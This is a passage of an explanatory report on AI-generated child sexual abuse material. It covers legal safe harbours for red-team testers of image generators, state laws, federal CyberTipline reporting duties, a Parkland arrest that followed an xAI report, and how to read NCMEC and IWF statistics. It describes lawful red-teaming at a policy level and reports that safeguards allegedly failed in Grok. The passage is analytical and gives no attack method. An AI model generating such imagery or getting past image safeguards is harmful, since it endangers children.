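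The United States had no federal protection for testers when Mithani wrote in September 2025, and no later law providing it has been found. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour, which would guarantee that testers who follow set rules are not prosecuted. She repeated the call in The New York Times after the Grok episode, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page. The Department of Justice could instead promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise.

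The main danger of a safe harbour is that offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would reduce the danger but also leave out independent researchers, who have less reason to hide bad results. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, supports changing the law but expresses doubt that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. A company that does not want to test could still decline under a safe harbour, though it would have one less excuse.

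Arkansas has gone further than most states. The Arkansas Legislature's *HB1877* (2025) exempts online services that generate illegal images during good-faith testing meant to prevent, detect or reduce the risk of AI systems making them. The governor signed it in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences related to child sexual abuse*. Another Arkansas law from the same month, which Kamachee and colleagues cite, lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make deepfakes. The two laws complement each other, because a company can hardly show that its safeguards are reasonable if it isn't allowed to test them. But the testing exemption cannot protect anyone from federal charges.

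Read literally, Florida's exception for law-enforcement investigations would not protect a company's testers. It does not cover creating images, so it would not protect even a detective who asked A2E for an illegal image to see whether the service would make it, though a prosecutor seems very unlikely to charge the detective.

Companies can do some testing without producing CSAM. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, a guide from the industry group Tech Coalition, recommends realistic tests that stay within the law. A company can test its request check with the generator switched off, so no picture results. It can also test a model's abilities separately. Thorn suggests treating a model as capable of producing CSAM if it can make both an image of a child and an image of a nude adult. A company can also run its age classifier on lawful pictures of adults to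 count how often it mistakes them for minors. Counting how often it fails to flag minors is much harder, because that requires illegal images.

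## Reports to the authorities and what "cooperating" means

A US provider that learns of CSAM on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, but it does not have to look for it. A2E says it has been "cooperating with law enforcement", which may mean that it did what the law already required or that it did much more.

### The federal duty to report

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a provider to file a report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to a child pornography offence, child sex trafficking or the online enticement of a minor. Reporting is optional if the facts suggest only that someone may be planning a child pornography offence.

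The provider must give its contact details and the facts. It can decide whether to include the user's email and internet addresses, the time and place of the upload, or the images. A company can therefore obey the law with a report that is almost useless to the police.

After filing a report, the provider must keep the report's contents for a year, along with any other easily accessible files that give context. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the period was 90 days until May 2024, so a provider could delete evidence before a busy police unit asked for it.

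A provider with fewer than 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $600,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $850,000 for each later failure. For larger providers, the limits are $850,000 and $1 million. Before 2024, they were $150,000 and $300,000 for providers of any size. The US attorney general enforces these rules, so Uthmeier cannot use them against A2E.

Section 2258A explicitly does not require providers to monitor users or scan their files. One reason is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If Congress ordered companies to scan, courts might treat them as the government's agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. But a provider that runs no checks and reads no complaints will rarely know enough to be required to report anything.

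### Whether the duty covers an image generator

The reporting law applies to companies that let people send electronic communications, or that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. A hosted image generator seems to fit, since it processes users' requests on its own computers. The National Association of Attorneys General says the reporting duties extend to AI companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have filed reports.

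The duty to report is less certain for images of invented children. Section 2258A does not list section 1466A, the obscenity offence, among the crimes providers must report, although an earlier law, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of child pornography by electronic communication service providers*, did. However, section 2258A covers the main child pornography offences, and the federal definition of child pornography includes computer-generated images that look like a real minor. A provider therefore probably has to report a realistic image but not a cartoon. Reporting a realistic image is also the safer choice because the provider usually can't tell whether the child exists.

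Many newer AI platforms operate from overseas and may not have to report to US authorities, according to Torrence White, an FBI supervisor cited in Hoodline's *Baytown Man at Center of Houston's First AI Child Sex Abuse Case* (2026). Foreign companies that volunteer to report make up 23% of the more than 2,000 companies registered to file reports, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A2E's location is unclear, so it is also unclear whether the company has a duty to report.

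### From an xAI report to an arrest in Parkland

A case from Parkland, in South Florida, shows what can happen after a provider reports a user. The accused man has not been convicted.

xAI employees viewed 29 AI-generated images that an X user had allegedly made with Grok, then reported them to NCMEC, according to Parkland Talk's *Parkland Man Accused of Creating AI Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026). NCMEC is a private non-profit with no power of arrest. Its staff and software assess each report, try to locate the offence, and make the report available to a suitable police agency. In the United States this is often an Internet Crimes Against Children task force, a regional group of police agencies that investigates online abuse.

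In May 2026 the South Florida task force received the tip. Detectives linked the X account to a 25-year-old man and got a warrant to search it. They say they found more than 13,000 media files in the account, along with the requests used to make the images. On 10 July they searched his home and arrested him.

*Parkland man accused of creating AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (Batchelor, 2026) reports that the images appeared to derive from photographs of real children, some of whom the man had close contact with. He faces five counts over generated CSAM, five of possessing CSAM and one of compiling child pornography on a computer. Detectives say he admitted owning the account and altering images of minors. CBS News' *Parkland man released on bond after arrest for AI-generated child porn* reported that he later left jail on bond. No report of a plea or verdict was found.

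The fact that xAI's employees looked at the images could matter in court. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software flagged but no employee viewed. The Ninth Circuit required one in United States v. Wilson (2021), while the Sixth Circuit had allowed a detective to open such files without one in United States v. Miller (2020). Police have a stronger argument for opening files without a warrant when an employee has already seen the same images.

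The report helped the police, but it is also evidence against xAI's safeguards. If the allegations are true, Grok made at least 29 illegal images before the company reported the user.

In 2025, more than 10% of the tech industry's reports lacked enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence had occurred. More than half of xAI's reports had this problem, though NCMEC saw significant improvement in early 2026. That April, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa wrote to several companies about poor reports, according to The Washington Times (2026).

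xAI says that its reports in 2026 had contributed to at least 244 arrests by mid-July, as Quartz noted. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The ratio is a poor measure of their quality, because investigations take months and most CyberTipline reports concern users outside the United States.

### Four meanings of "cooperating"

Whether a provider broke the law depends mainly on what it did and knew when its system made the images. Most cooperation comes later, so it can be good evidence of how a company responds to a problem, but it cannot settle whether the company committed an offence.

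A2E may have been reporting users without being asked. If so, it had some way of noticing abuse and acted on what it found, which would make it harder to argue that the company meant to help those users. But a US company has to report the CSAM it knows about, so A2E might only have been obeying the law. The reports would also show that A2E knew people were misusing its service. Federal law protects a provider from most claims over reporting an image, but not from claims over making it. The city of Baltimore and the Tennessee teenagers have sued xAI despite its tens of thousands of reports.

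A2E may instead have answered a subpoena or a search warrant. If detectives found illegal pictures on a suspect's laptop, traced them to A2E and demanded the account records, the company could send everything the next day and truthfully say that it had cooperated, even if it had never caught an offender itself. A prompt and full answer would show that the company kept usable records and did not obstruct the police, but it would reveal very little about the company's safeguards.

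Helping an investigation of the company itself is riskier and therefore more informative. A company might let investigators interview its engineers, or volunteer internal messages that no subpoena covered. But a guilty company may have more reason to do this than an innocent one, because prosecutors and judges often treat cooperative companies more leniently. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, for example, cooperation reduces a convicted company's fine.

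Finally, A2E may have changed its product, for instance by blocking sexual edits of uploaded photographs. This would probably do the most to protect children, but it would also suggest that the company could have acted earlier. Florida's rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using a later precaution to prove negligence or culpable conduct, partly so that companies are not afraid to fix a danger. The change would not undo any offence the company had already committed.

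The phrase "law enforcement" perhaps fits help with cases against users slightly better than it fits the other meanings. This is only a guess, based on the idea that a company under investigation by Uthmeier might be expected to mention his office.

### A2E in NCMEC's counts by company

NCMEC publishes the number of reports each company files. NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) does not list A2E under that name. It is unclear whether A2E appears in the lists for 2024 and 2025.

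A2E's absence from the 2023 list means little, since it may not have offered image generation then or could have reported under its legal name. Most registered companies also file no reports in a given year, and just over 300 filed any in 2025. If A2E appears in a later list, its number of reports will be hard to interpret without knowing how many images the service made and how it checked them. A high number could mean that many users were abusing the service, or that the company was good at catching the few who did.

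### What the figures on AI-generated CSAM count

CyberTipline reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Very few of the 2025 reports were clearly about someone making or possessing AI-generated CSAM, as the breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* shows:

| Type of report in 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM that Amazon found in AI training data | 1.1 million |
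| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a written request | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no written request in the report | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to classify | 133,000 |

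NCMEC adds up the three categories about users' images to count more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM. About 80% of these reports are in the category without a written request, where it must often be hard to tell what the user wanted the AI to do.

Amazon's reports are about a different problem. The company checked material it had gathered to train its models and removed what it found before training, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). It deliberately set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, which produced many false positives. Amazon counted 1,120,171 reports of suspected CSAM in 2025, compared with 26,500 of confirmed CSAM.

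News reports presented Amazon's early figures as a surge in AI-generated abuse. All 380,000 of its reports from the first half of 2025 were matches to known CSAM, and none involved AI-generated images, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The confusion comes partly from the CyberTipline form, which has a box labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies mean different things when they tick it.

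NCMEC's staff also label individual files. They classed more than 158,000 images and videos submitted between 2023 and 2025 as AI-generated, whereas the companies that sent them had marked only about 11,000. The staff's count is a better measure of AI-generated CSAM than the number of reports, because someone has assessed each file. But it includes only files that companies and the public sent in, and staff may miss the most realistic fakes.

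The Internet Watch Foundation counts images and videos that its own analysts have assessed. In 2025 they judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse. They also identified 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. AI-generated material was still a small share of all the CSAM they dealt with. The foundation's numbers are much lower than NCMEC's, largely because it does not receive the bulk reports that US companies must send to the CyberTipline, so the two sets of figures cannot be added or directly compared.

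### Why the number of reports rises

Bulk reporting by Amazon explains most of the jump in 2025. Without it, NCMEC's total would have been about 400,000, which is still roughly six times the 2024 figure.

Better detection and wider reporting rules can also raise the number of reports. OpenAI's reports increased from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The company attributed this to more capacity to review content, new ways to upload images and a growing number of users, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI reports users' requests and uploads as well as generated images, so the increase does not mean that ChatGPT made 80 times as much CSAM. CyberTipline reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025 after Congress made such reports compulsory.

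The number of reports can also fall for reasons unrelated to abuse. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports of all kinds in 2023 and 21.3 million in 2025. Coffren (2025), testifying to the Senate for NCMEC, linked the drop in 2024 to companies bundling related reports, encryption that hides messages from the companies carrying them, and less reporting by some platforms.

However, some of the rise in AI-generated CSAM is almost certainly real. The best evidence is the Internet Watch Foundation's count of videos, which rose from 13 to 3,443. Its analysts checked the material, and a change in a few companies' reporting habits could not easily explain the increase. Changes in where analysts searched may have contributed, but realistic AI video also became much easier to make over the same period.
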